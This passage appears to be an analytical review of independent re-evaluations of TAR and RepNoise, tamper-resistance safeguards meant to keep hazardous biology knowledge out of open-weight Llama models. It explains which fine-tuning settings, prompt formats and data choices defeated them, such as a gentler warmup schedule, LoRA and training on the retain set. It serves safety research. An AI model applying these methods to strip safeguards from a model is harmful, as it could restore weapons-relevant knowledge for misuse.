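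It is less clear how firmly the new tests support the 500-step claim, because the revision still reports averages. If two runs of an attack ended at 27% and the third at 63%, the average would be 39%, which looks like a modest weakening even though one run in three broke the safeguard. Even three clear failures of an attack would be weak evidence about a single configuration. If the attack's true success rate were 30%, all three runs would fail about a third of the time, and at the usual 95% level, three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The developers' case is stronger than that calculation suggests, since they ran 26 configurations three times each and most of them are closely related. Their case would have been easier to judge if they had published the highest score from each set of three runs.

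The revision still contains a graph of a 1,000-step attack in which the safeguard holds to the end. The attacker's loss stops improving after 200 steps and never falls below 7, which corresponds to a probability of less than 0.1% for the right token. The developers present the graph as evidence that TAR can withstand attacks much longer than those in its training. The graph shows that this can happen, but the five repeats elsewhere in the paper show that other data orders can end differently, so the single run alone gives too favourable an impression.

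TAR's protection is consistent in attacks of up to 500 steps but unreliable by 1,000. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps roughly doubles the compute required, so an attacker who can run the shorter attack can easily run the longer one. A limited budget is a weak reason to stop at 500 steps when the whole run takes four processors.

### A second outside test

In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR with both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Zhang found that TAR made the model more resistant than one without safeguards, but that the same attack could succeed from some initializations and fail from others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because a single failure of the safeguard may be enough for someone to misuse the model.

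"Initialization" can mean several things here. Full-parameter training starts from the released model's weights, so the runs presumably differed in their other random choices. In LoRA training, some entries in the added matrices start at random values, so the seed also changes the starting point. Either way, her result agrees with the Princeton and Google experiments and with the developers' own five repeats. It also supports the developers on one point, that TAR is better than nothing.

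### The parallel case of RepNoise

The problem extended beyond TAR. Qi and colleagues ran the same kinds of test on Representation Noising (RepNoise), a defence against harmful fine-tuning published by Domenic Rosati and colleagues in 2024. RepNoise trains a model so that its hidden states on harmful questions and answers look like random noise, while an ordinary loss on other text preserves its useful abilities. Rosati's team reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

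The original TAR code presented the training examples in a fixed order and, during testing, always chose the model's most probable next token, so nothing in the evaluation was random. The re-evaluators reproduced the published results with this setup. They then turned on shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At the two highest of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. With the standard Hugging Face trainer, the attacks worked more consistently, and the protected model was as vulnerable as the unprotected one.

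The RepNoise code also counted padding and the user's question in the attacker's loss, so the attack partly trained the model to predict that text. Qi and colleagues counted only the answer. In the original evaluation, 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. Qi and colleagues therefore built separate sets, with 4,986 harmful examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test, and found no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise.

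Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had also found little protection in RepNoise. In their refusal tests after fine-tuning attacks, hostile prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model and 72.5% of the time against an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison is loose because the two started from different Meta models, but it shows no sign of an advantage for RepNoise.

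Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the RepNoise model separately on two sets of only 100 examples, none of which contained a harmful request. One set taught the model to adopt the persona of an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers by agreeing. The researchers drew the other from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, using a method for finding harmless data that weakens safety training. Although the sets were not random samples of what an innocent user might choose, they could not teach the model how to answer a harmful question. After 25 passes over either set, the model had largely regained its ability to answer such questions. Qi and colleagues concluded that RepNoise may never have removed the harmful information.

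## Changing the schedule, the adapter or the data

An attacker who changes only the seed still needs some luck. Qi and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule, which weights the attack updated and what text it used. Some of these changes restored the biology score far more reliably than a new seed did.

Tamirisa and colleagues had varied several settings that the re-evaluators kept fixed. The table compares the biosecurity attacks in the revised TAR paper with those in the re-evaluation.

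| Setting | Tamirisa and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Constant; short warmup; decay with periodic restarts | Constant; short warmup; longer warmup followed by decay |
| Weights updated | All, or LoRA | All, or LoRA |
| Text | Forget set; retain set; one after the other; unseen biology text | Forget set; retain set |
| Maximum learning rate | Three values | One value |
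| Optimizer | AdamW and three others | AdamW |
| Number of steps | 500 | 1,000 |

### A gentler schedule

One of the developers' original attacks used 30 steps of warmup and then a constant learning rate. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup and then lowered the rate gradually, keeping the text, optimizer, maximum rate, batch size and total number of steps the same. With the developers' software, the original attack only sometimes restored the WMDP-Bio score, while the modified attack consistently restored most of the lost accuracy. The modified attack worked even better with Hugging Face's standard trainer.

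The change required no extra computation, since both versions take about $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. The new attack was also milder. Its learning rate rises linearly and then falls smoothly to zero, averaging about half its maximum, so the typical update is about half as large as under a constant rate. TAR therefore sometimes withstood a stronger attack but failed against a weaker one, which is odd for a defence meant to increase the effort an attacker needs.

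Tamirisa and colleagues had tested warmup and decay separately, but not together. Three of the 26 attacks in their revised list use a short warmup. Two others use a schedule called SGDR, which lowers the learning rate and resets it to the maximum at intervals, but these start at the full rate, without warmup. A long warmup was also an ordinary choice. When they trained three of the competing unlearning methods, they tried no warmup and a warmup much longer than 30 steps, and kept the long one because it worked best.

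The re-evaluators changed the warmup and the decay together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed to the result. They attribute it mainly to the warmup.

### An unstable start or a lasting plateau

To find out why some attacks failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient across all the weights. In two of the original attacks, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients caused very large updates, which damaged the model. If they are right, much of TAR's protection comes from making the attacker's training unstable.

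They designed the gentler schedule to test this diagnosis. It largely removed the spike, and the loss then fell smoothly to about zero. This is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than if they had tried many schedules and explained afterwards why one worked.

Tamirisa and colleagues describe the protection as a lasting plateau at a high loss. In one of their attacks, the model's entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps. They take this as clear evidence that TAR works as intended, because it trains the model to have maximum entropy after an attack. They also cite the 500-step plateau that appeared with all five data orders, and the longer plateaus they got when they trained TAR against longer simulated attacks.

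The instability account explains the spike and why a gentler start removes it. It also fits TAR's training, in which every simulated attack began abruptly at the full learning rate. Training could therefore lower TAR's loss by finding weights that made an abrupt start harmful to the attack. The simulated attacks would not have revealed that a gradual start worked better.

The plateau account explains the entropy better. An update that only damaged the model could leave it confidently predicting the wrong words, so damage alone doesn't obviously explain why its predictions spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. It's also unclear why simulating 64 steps rather than 8 would lengthen the plateau if only the first few steps matter.

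Both accounts could be right, since an unstable start may lead to a long plateau. AdamW's update rule suggests one way this could happen. Leaving out a small extra term that shrinks the weights, AdamW changes each weight by

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the running averages of the weight's gradients and of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the first step, $\hat m_t$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equals its absolute value. The weight therefore moves by about the learning rate, whether the gradient is 1 or 1,000.

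A huge gradient does not by itself produce a huge first update, which complicates the suspected mechanism. But it does mean the loss is very steep, so even an update of ordinary size may do a lot of damage. Warmup would still help because it makes the early updates smaller.

The running average of squares also changes slowly: with AdamW's usual settings, a gradient keeps more than a third of its original influence on it after 1,000 steps. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 100 in the first step and 1 in every later step. AdamW would move that weight at only about a tenth of its normal pace at step 100, and about a quarter at step 500. A brief spike could therefore slow the attack for hundreds of steps, which would look like a plateau, but neither group tested this.

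The plateau disappeared when the attacker used a schedule with a gentler start, keeping the same text and the same number of steps. The developers measured a real delay, but whatever its mechanism, an attacker can avoid it by changing an ordinary setting.

The details of the diagnosis are less certain. One of the attacks with a spike already had 30 steps of warmup, and its first update used only about a thirtieth of the full learning rate, so the instability can't come solely from an oversized first update. Qi and colleagues rightly say only that TAR's effectiveness "may rely" on unstable early steps.

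### LoRA instead of full training

The re-evaluators also repeated a LoRA attack from the TAR paper that otherwise matches one of the full-parameter attacks, with the same text, learning rate, constant schedule, batch size and number of steps. The attack restored much of the WMDP-Bio score with both the developers' software and the standard trainer.

Qi and colleagues note that the original TAR paper had already reported this weakness to LoRA but didn't emphasise it in its security claims. In the revision, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to LoRA varies and attribute this to its sensitivity to the choice of simulated attacks, none of which used LoRA.

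LoRA is a common way to fine-tune large models, particularly for people with limited hardware. The LoRA attack was more effective than the corresponding full-parameter attack, and the re-evaluators estimated that it took about 20% fewer arithmetic operations.

Neither group explains why LoRA works so well against TAR. LoRA may have much the same effect as a warmup. Standard implementations initially set one of its two thin matrices to zero, so their product, which is the change to the model, also starts at zero and grows gradually. Alternatively, TAR may have made the loss hard to reduce along the paths that full-parameter attacks take, while LoRA's more restricted updates follow other paths. Loss and gradient curves from a LoRA attack would help decide between these explanations, but Qi and colleagues plotted them only for full-parameter attacks.

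The developers' averages hide the LoRA result, because only two of their 26 revised biosecurity attacks use it. Suppose both restored the score completely, to 70.5%, and the other 24 left it at its pre-attack level of 28.1%. The average would be

$$\frac{2 \times 70.5 + 24 \times 28.1}{26} \approx 31.4\%.$$

That is lower than the 35.2% average the developers report, so a safeguard could fail completely against one of the most common fine-tuning methods and still have a better average than TAR's. Qi and colleagues made the same objection to the original list of 28 attacks, two of which used LoRA, and argued that the two failures deserved more emphasis than the average.

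### Learning rates and optimizers

The re-evaluators tested different schedules in their attacks on TAR, but always used AdamW and the same maximum learning rate. The evidence on other optimizers and maximum rates comes from the developers.

Besides AdamW, Tamirisa and colleagues used three optimizers in two biosecurity attacks each: Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no decay schedule; Adadelta, which, like AdamW, scales its updates by past gradients; and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Nesterov momentum, a simpler method that follows an average of recent gradients. The developers report that TAR kept the score near chance in nearly all their attacks.

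The attacks with SGD and Adadelta were probably weak because the same learning rate produces different step sizes in different optimizers. AdamW rescales the gradient, so a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ moves a weight by roughly that amount in the first step. Plain SGD multiplies the rate by the unscaled gradient. If a gradient with a norm of 1 is spread evenly over eight billion weights, the gradient for each weight is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and SGD at the same rate moves the weight by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, some 90,000 times less than AdamW.

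Momentum would increase the SGD updates, and TAR's huge early gradients could increase them further, but they would have to make up for a very large difference. Adadelta raises a similar problem. Its learning rate is normally 1 in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use, but TAR's developers set it to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$.

Almost any safeguard would survive an attack that barely changes the model. TAR's developers found that the competing safeguards withstood a small number of their attacks, as expected if some of the attacks were weak. The SGD and Adadelta runs are therefore weak evidence for TAR, though they count towards its average.

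Tamirisa and colleagues concede that TAR's resistance varies for some learning rates outside those it was trained on. Training simulated biosecurity attacks at two rates, and the only other rate in the test list is a tenth of the smaller one. If they mean the size of the rate and not its schedule, TAR had trouble with attacks that used smaller steps. This would fit the instability diagnosis, since a low rate keeps the early updates small without any warmup. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

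### Training on the retain set alone

Last, the re-evaluators kept the gentler schedule and the attack's other settings but replaced the forget passages with retain passages, which a model trained with TAR is still supposed to be able to handle. The WMDP-Bio score again largely recovered, with both the developers' software and the standard trainer. This attack took about 2.8 times as many operations as the one on forget passages.

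TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, tested two attacks that trained only on the retain set. These ran for 500 steps at a constant learning rate, and the developers report that nearly all the attacks they tested failed. Training on the retain text may therefore restore the score only with a gentler schedule or a longer run, and the re-evaluators used both.

Qi and colleagues argue that TAR probably left the knowledge in the model's weights and only made it inaccessible. If a model has really lost the information needed for a task, they reason, training on text without that information should not bring the ability back. But training on the retain set, which should contain nothing that TAR was meant to remove, restored the score.

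The argument depends on the retain set having no useful information, which is doubtful. The developers filtered text from the Pile for relevance to biology, then split off the cellular biology as the forget set. The retain set may therefore contain a good deal of other biology, as well as some wrongly labelled passages, and general biology could help a model answer some of the WMDP-Bio questions. The retain set is probably relevant to the test, even though Qi and colleagues describe it as irrelevant to knowledge of biological weapons.

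(The contaminated data that led the developers to replace TAR-Bio-v1 came from a separate collection of instructions. The re-evaluators didn't use that collection in this attack.)

Even so, the retain set seems too small to have taught the model everything it recovered. The attack went through 42,426 passages about one and a half times. Some of them may have supplied relevant facts, but they probably didn't reteach most of the expert knowledge the original model had learned from a far larger body of text.

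The scores in other fields are better evidence that knowledge remained in the weights. With some seeds, training on the retain set also restored TAR-Bio-v2's scores in chemistry and cybersecurity. Biology text can't teach a model much about computer security, so the cybersecurity knowledge must still have been there. However, the developers had not targeted cybersecurity in this model, and TAR had suppressed it only as a side effect. TAR may have damaged the biology knowledge more thoroughly.

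TAR's training objective gives no reason to expect deletion either. The tamper-resistance loss rewards spread-out predictions, whether the model produces them by losing the knowledge or by failing to use it.

The developers got one contrary result when they fine-tuned the biosecurity and chemistry models on economics text to check whether people could still adapt them for harmless purposes.

| Model | Economics score before and after (%) | WMDP score in the protected field before and after (%) |
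|---|---|---|
| TAR biosecurity model | 59.7 → 64.7 | 28.1 → 30.1 |
| TAR chemistry model | 58.6 → 62.8 | 28.4 → 27.5 |

Both models learned some economics, and neither regained much of the suppressed knowledge. If any ordinary training could uncover hidden knowledge, the biology score should have risen more. But the developers used a different optimizer from the retain-set attack and a learning rate ten times lower. The result could mean that an attacker needs biology text, or only that this training was too mild to disturb the safeguard.

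Training on economics text with the settings of the retain-set attack would help separate these explanations. So would training on the retain set with a model that had never learned the suppressed biology, to see how much a model learns from that text alone. Neither group reports such a test. The existing results make it likely that TAR hid much of the knowledge, but they don't show how much of the recovered biology score came from hidden knowledge and how much from new learning.

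Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about RepNoise, and they cite concurrent work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues that raises the same doubt about other unlearning methods. They advise caution in using the word "unlearning". This criticism applies more to how TAR is described than to its stated goal of preventing the model from producing text about weapons. A safeguard that hides knowledge could meet that goal for as long as nobody can undo it.

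If general biology text can restore the hazardous knowledge, an attacker does not need to find hazardous material first, and a biologist who fine-tunes the model for her own work might weaken the safeguard by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues warn users of a different accident, in which some forget-set text gets into their data and the fine-tuned model performs poorly. The outcome of fine-tuning may depend on the schedule and the seed as much as on the text.

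### Whether developers can patch the weaknesses

The developers reply that they can train TAR against an attack once they know about it. In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work could easily fix the weaknesses to LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates. They support this with an experiment on attacks that use both retain and forget text, which had broken earlier versions of TAR.

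The developers compared a model trained without any simulated attack of this kind with one trained against it:

| Simulated attacks in TAR's training | WMDP-Bio after the mixed-text attacks (%) | WMDP-Bio after all 26 attacks, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mixed-text attack | 58.7 | 44.9 |
| With the mixed-text attack | 29.7 | 35.2 |

The patch clearly worked against the attack it was meant for, lowering the score by 29 points to near chance. It also worked against a longer and somewhat different version of that attack. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps and went from retain text to forget text, whereas the test attacks lasted 500 steps and, according to the paper's appendix, used the forget text first.

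The benefit extended to other attacks. Only two of the 26 test attacks used mixed text, and better resistance to those two accounts for about 2.2 points of the 9.7-point fall in the overall average. The average score after the other 24 attacks must therefore have fallen by about 8 points. This is good evidence that adding one kind of attack can improve resistance to others, although the developers don't show which of the 24 it improved resistance to.

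But the biosecurity model already had the patch when LoRA and the gentler schedule restored the score, so the patch did not make TAR resistant to every new attack. The mixed-text attack used a new sequence of text but the same optimizer, schedule and type of training as the other simulated attacks. The patch is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for a different schedule or for LoRA.

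Adding LoRA to the simulated attacks looks fairly simple. The software could run a short LoRA attack, add the resulting change to the original weights and calculate TAR's loss as before. A longer warmup is harder to include, because the re-evaluators' warmup lasts longer than an entire 64-step simulated attack. The developers would have to simulate more steps, which makes training take more compute, or compress the schedule and hope that the resistance carried over to the full-length one.

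A model patched in this way might also lose more of its general ability. The developers had already accepted a lower MMLU score in return for more resistance, and they don't know how much more ability the model would lose if they used TAR to resist a wider range of attacks. An attacker can also choose a new setting after the developers release the model, when they can no longer patch the copies in circulation.

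In the February 2025 revision, no TAR model for biosecurity, chemistry, cybersecurity or refusals was trained against LoRA or warmup, the two changes that had broken the biosecurity model. Tamirisa and colleagues suggested that these weaknesses would be easy to fix, but they did not test this on either change.

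## Tests of the released models without fine-tuning

All the attacks described so far change the model's weights. Qi and colleagues also tested the two biosecurity checkpoints as released, by asking them questions. This is the easiest way to check whether the safeguard worked before any attack, and it also shows how much less useful the safeguard makes the model for other purposes.

### The same questions in chat format

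The standard WMDP prompt presents a question and four lettered options as plain text. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a chat model, and applications normally wrap a user's message in a chat template, a fixed set of special markers that show where the message begins and ends and where the answer should start. Qi and colleagues wrapped the WMDP-Bio questions in Llama 3's official template without changing their wording.

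TAR-Bio-v1 mostly replied in free text that didn't necessarily begin with an answer letter, so the re-evaluators had both human readers and OpenAI's GPT-4o identify the option given in each reply. Accuracy was consistently above 45% with either method. The standard test had given 24.0%, about the same as guessing.

The unprotected model scores 71.1% on the standard test, so v1 had kept at least two fifths of that model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The new method was also stricter in one respect, because replies with no identifiable answer counted as wrong. A model that wrote nonsense would therefore score close to zero rather than 25%.

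### How the standard scoring arrived at 25%

The standard scoring compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and does not use a written answer.

Recording the most probable of the four letters as the answer works well if the model's next word is likely to be a letter. But if the model gives "The" a 90% probability and each letter between 0.001% and 0.002%, the software still records the letter with 0.002%, although that tiny difference may be unrelated to the option the model would go on to give. TAR may make this worse because it trains for spread-out predictions on biology text, which can leave the four letters almost equally probable.

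The re-evaluators also kept the letter scoring and varied only the prompt. Besides the chat template, they tried adding Llama 3's special token for the start of a text, which the standard test software leaves out.

| Prompt (WMDP-Bio, letter scoring, %) | No safeguard | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Plain text with start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
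| Chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Chat template with start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

One extra token raised v1's WMDP-Bio score by almost 16 points. The benchmark has 1,273 questions, so a score from random guessing has a standard error of only about 1.2 points, and luck can't account for the rise. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that v1 still contained the knowledge, since neither the wording nor the scoring changed.

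The unprotected model scored 15 to 23 points lower with the chat template. The template presumably didn't change how much biology the model knew, so letter scoring can understate an ordinary model's knowledge too. The free-text test of v1 used both the template and the start marker. Letter scoring with both gives 35.4%, so reading the replies instead added about ten points or more.

The developers had followed WMDP's official procedure, but that procedure assumes that a model which knows the answer will rank its letter first. A safeguard can stop the model from doing so without removing the knowledge. Qi and colleagues also argue that a model may lose what it needs to produce the right letter and still be able to answer in its own words. They used the plain prompt for their fine-tuned models as well, so some low-scoring attacks may have recovered more knowledge than the scores show.

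### Contaminated data and the retrained model

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to TAR's retain set, which included Magpie-Align, a collection of instructions and answers, alongside passages from the Pile. They report in the revised paper that Magpie-Align contained a significant amount of forget-set content, and that this left v1 vulnerable to changes in the prompt.

The explanation fits the way TAR works. If some of the retain data are questions and answers about biology, training on them would push the model to keep its knowledge of biology for that kind of text, while the rest of the training suppresses it in ordinary passages. The model can do both by treating the two kinds of text differently. A chat prompt looks more like an instruction than like a passage from the Pile, which may be why it brought some of the knowledge back.

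The developers removed the contaminated data and trained TAR-Bio-v2 with the same method and hyperparameters. Qi and colleagues had already finished testing v1 and describe the new release as independent of their work. They then ran the same tests on v2 and confirmed that the effect was gone. V2's score stayed between 24.3% and 28.1% with all four prompts, and reading its replies as free text no longer produced a jump. The developers' explanation is probably right, because the data was the only thing they deliberately changed, although one retraining doesn't prove it.

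The TAR paper's threat model covers fine-tuning and excludes hostile prompts, known as jailbreaks. That exclusion is a poor defence of v1, because the official chat template is the normal way to use the model. The exclusion is fair to v2, which passed this test. However, v2 had not necessarily lost the knowledge, since fine-tuning on the retain set later restored most of its score.

### Answers to harmless biology questions

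Qi and colleagues suspected that making v2 safer had also made it worse at ordinary biology. To test this, they had GPT-4o write BenignBio, a set of 100 basic questions such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none would help anyone build a weapon.

They measured the fluency of the answers with perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

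where $p_i$ is the probability that a separate language model gives to the $i$-th token after reading the ones before it. The separate model here was GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Ordinary English is fairly predictable and gets a low value, while a string of unrelated words gets a high one.

| Prompt (perplexity of answers) | No safeguard | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
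|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| Plain text with start marker | 3.4 | 3.2 | 91.6 |
| Chat template | 5.8 | 2.4 | 45.0 |
| Chat template with start marker | 6.0 | 7.1 | 59.0 |

The re-evaluators' main comparison uses the plain prompt, where perplexity rose from 3.8 to 16.4, v2's best result of the four. When asked what microbiology is, v2 produced fragments of computer code mixed with words in several languages and scripts.

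Perplexity is a crude measure of answer quality. Perplexity under GPT-2 doesn't measure accuracy, so a fluent falsehood scores well, and so does repetitive text, because it is easy to predict. The 2.4 for v1 in the chat template therefore doesn't show that its answers were better than the unprotected model's. The 16.4 for v2 may understate how bad its answers were, since one published answer, to a request to define enzymes, ends by repeating the same numeral over and over. But the difference between the two checkpoints is large with every prompt, and the published examples are plainly nonsense.

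The nonsense looks much like the output TAR trains for. A model with close to maximum entropy picks almost at random from its whole vocabulary, which includes code and many languages. TAR was meant to cause this on forget-set text after an attack, but in v2 it happened before any attack and on school-level questions. The forget set probably contributed, since it is largely cellular biology and nothing in the training teaches the model to distinguish enzymes in general from their use in weapons.

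The contaminated data weakened v1's safeguard, but they probably also preserved its ability to discuss ordinary biology. The developers removed the data, and the resulting model resists a change of prompt but can't reliably explain what microbiology is. A retain set with harmless biology and no hazardous biology might avoid both problems, though someone would have to decide which biology is hazardous.

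### General ability

The damage was not confined to biology. Qi and colleagues ran both checkpoints on seven common tests of general ability.

| Test | What it measures | No safeguard | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (%) | School arithmetic problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (%) | Harder mathematics | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
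| BBH (%) | 23 tasks that language models find hard | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (%) | Writing short programs | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Conversation, graded by GPT-4 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | Truthful and informative answers | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |

The re-evaluators ran each test five times, and the uncertainties are far smaller than the losses in arithmetic and programming. They tried each model with and without the start marker and reported the better result for each test, which favors TAR. v2 scored 0.1% on GSM8K, 0.2% on BBH and 0% on HumanEval with the marker, and only 2.3 on MT-Bench without it. v2 therefore can't achieve all the scores in the table with the same prompt, whereas the unprotected model does about equally well either way on most of the tests.

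MMLU stands out because v2 kept about three quarters of the unprotected model's margin over guessing. It is also the only one of the seven tests that uses letter scoring, in which the model makes a single prediction and is correct if it ranks the right letter above the other three. For GSM8K, the model has to write out a solution and end with the answer in a set format.

Small faults in each prediction can ruin a long answer, because the model continues from whatever it has just written. Suppose each token has a 2% chance of being so odd that the text never becomes coherent again. A one-token answer would avoid this 98% of the time, but a 100-token answer only about 13% of the time ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). The figures are only an illustration, but a published GSM8K answer from v2 follows this pattern. It opens with the right name and number of eggs, then becomes incoherent within a few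 words. The model had evidently processed some of the question but couldn't write the answer.

So letter scoring made TAR look better by hiding biology knowledge that v1 still had and the damage to both checkpoints' writing.

Qi and colleagues describe the breakdown as mode collapse, and say in a footnote that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, had also observed it in TAR checkpoints. The footnote has no figures, so it is only modest support. Booster is itself a competing defence, and its design suggests that damage on this scale may not be inevitable. Like TAR, it simulates harmful fine-tuning, but for a single step, and it penalises

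$$h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right),$$

which is how much a step of size $\alpha$ lowers the loss $h$ on harmful data. The model can keep this difference small without having noisy predictions, whereas TAR rewards noisy predictions directly. The comparison goes only so far, because Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' behalf. The company then runs the training itself, so the customer can supply harmful data but can't change the schedule.

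### More harmful answers outside biology

The biosecurity checkpoints were also less likely than the original model to refuse harmful requests on other subjects. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 grades each response from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted the share with the worst grade. SORRY-Bench has 450 instructions, and a fine-tuned model judges whether each response is unsafe.

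| Test (harmful responses, %) | No safeguard | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

On HEx-PHI, v2's harmful responses rose from about 14 to about 62. Here too the re-evaluators reported the more favourable of two prompts for each model. Gibberish is unlikely to get the worst grade, so v2 must still have written coherently on at least some of these subjects.

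Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR training may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning often does. The biosecurity version of TAR doesn't train the model to keep refusing. Losing refusals is a drawback in a safety measure, but it is easier to repair than the garbled output on biology, because a developer could add refusals to the retain data.

The separate TAR model for refusals has a similar problem, according to the developers' own figures. Before any fine-tuning, hostile prompts succeeded against it 31.4% of the time, about 17 points more often than against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct (14.7%). After fine-tuning attacks on both models, they succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, about 9 points less often than against the ordinary one (72.5%). Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritize the score before attacks, and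 suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

### Restricted knowledge or a damaged model

A low WMDP score could mean that v2 has restricted knowledge of hazardous biology, or that it is a damaged model that does badly at many things. The multiple-choice results favour the first explanation, because TAR lowered scores much more on the biology questions than on the general ones. With letter scoring and a plain prompt, v2 gets 55.0% on MMLU and 28.1% on WMDP-Bio. A model that had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions would do badly on both.

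In its written answers, however, the model fails at harmless biology on BenignBio, so the restriction covers much more than hazardous knowledge. It also fails at math on GSM8K and coding on HumanEval, which looks like plain damage. These failures weaken one of the results in v2's favour, because a model that can't write a sensible definition of enzymes may fail to answer a WMDP question in free text even if it still has the knowledge.

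A garbled answer is as useless as a refusal to someone seeking help with a weapon, so the distinction doesn't matter to him until he tries to repair the model. It matters a good deal to everyone else, because the case for open weights is that people can use and adapt them, and few developers would replace an ordinary model with one that solves fewer than one in twenty school arithmetic problems. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers test a safeguard with several reasonable prompts and a wide range of benchmarks. For biosecurity, it would also help to report scores on hazardous and harmless biology side by side, in the same written format, since a targeted safeguard should produce a difference between them.

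### Adapting the model for harmless work

The developers fine-tuned a TAR model with two passes over economics text. Its score on MMLU's high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions rose by five points, while its WMDP-Bio score barely changed. This is some evidence that people can still adapt a TAR model.

The result shows that TAR doesn't block all further learning, which was a real possibility because the method works by making fine-tuning harder. It is less clear how much economics the model learned. TAR had already lowered the model's general scores, so some of the five-point gain may be knowledge it had before. The developers don't report fine-tuning the unprotected model on the same text for comparison. The test was also multiple choice, so it didn't measure whether the adapted model could write a usable paragraph about inflation.

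Tamirisa and colleagues consider TAR's loss of general ability after a failed attack acceptable, although many of the competing safeguards avoided it in their preliminary tests. They argue that the attacker is responsible for preserving the model's abilities while tampering with it. This is sound as an argument about attackers, since a defender has no duty to leave an attacker with a working model.

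The developers concede that TAR could be harder to use in practice because legitimate users would need to keep forget-set text out of their fine-tuning data. For the biosecurity model, this burden would fall mainly on biologists. A laboratory that wanted to train the model on its own papers about cells could hardly filter out cellular biology.

The argument about the attacker's responsibility also doesn't apply to the losses in arithmetic, programming and ordinary biology that Qi and colleagues found in models nobody had attacked. The developers acknowledge a trade-off between resistance and general ability, but in their biosecurity experiments they measured general ability only with MMLU questions, the kind of test on which the damage is hardest to see.

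## Systematic comparisons across many defended models

The evidence so far is almost all about TAR, with occasional comparisons to RepNoise and Booster. It doesn't show whether TAR was unusually weak or whether any safeguard added after pretraining (the first, long stage of training on general text) would have failed in the same way. Two groups have since each run one set of attacks on many defended models, including TAR.

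### Eight unlearning methods under the same attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added the TAR developers' own second release, for a total of 65 models. They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or the hidden states.

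The list had five methods besides TAR, RMU and RepNoise. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT) deliberately disturbs the hidden states during training. ELM trains the model to write as if it didn't know the subject. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, turns the hidden states on forget-set text at right angles to their original directions. PB&J projects the hidden states in a way that hurts performance on the forget set and changes other outputs as little as possible.

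To rank the methods, Che and colleagues defined an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W(\text{random})}.$$

$W$ is the WMDP-Bio score, $U$ is general ability, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the model after unlearning. A perfect method scores 1, and the original model scores 0. MT-Bench makes up half of $U$. MMLU and AGIEval, another multiple-choice exam, make up a quarter each. The table shows the best-scoring checkpoint for each method.

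| Model | WMDP-Bio before attacks (%) | WMDP-Bio after the strongest tampering attack (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
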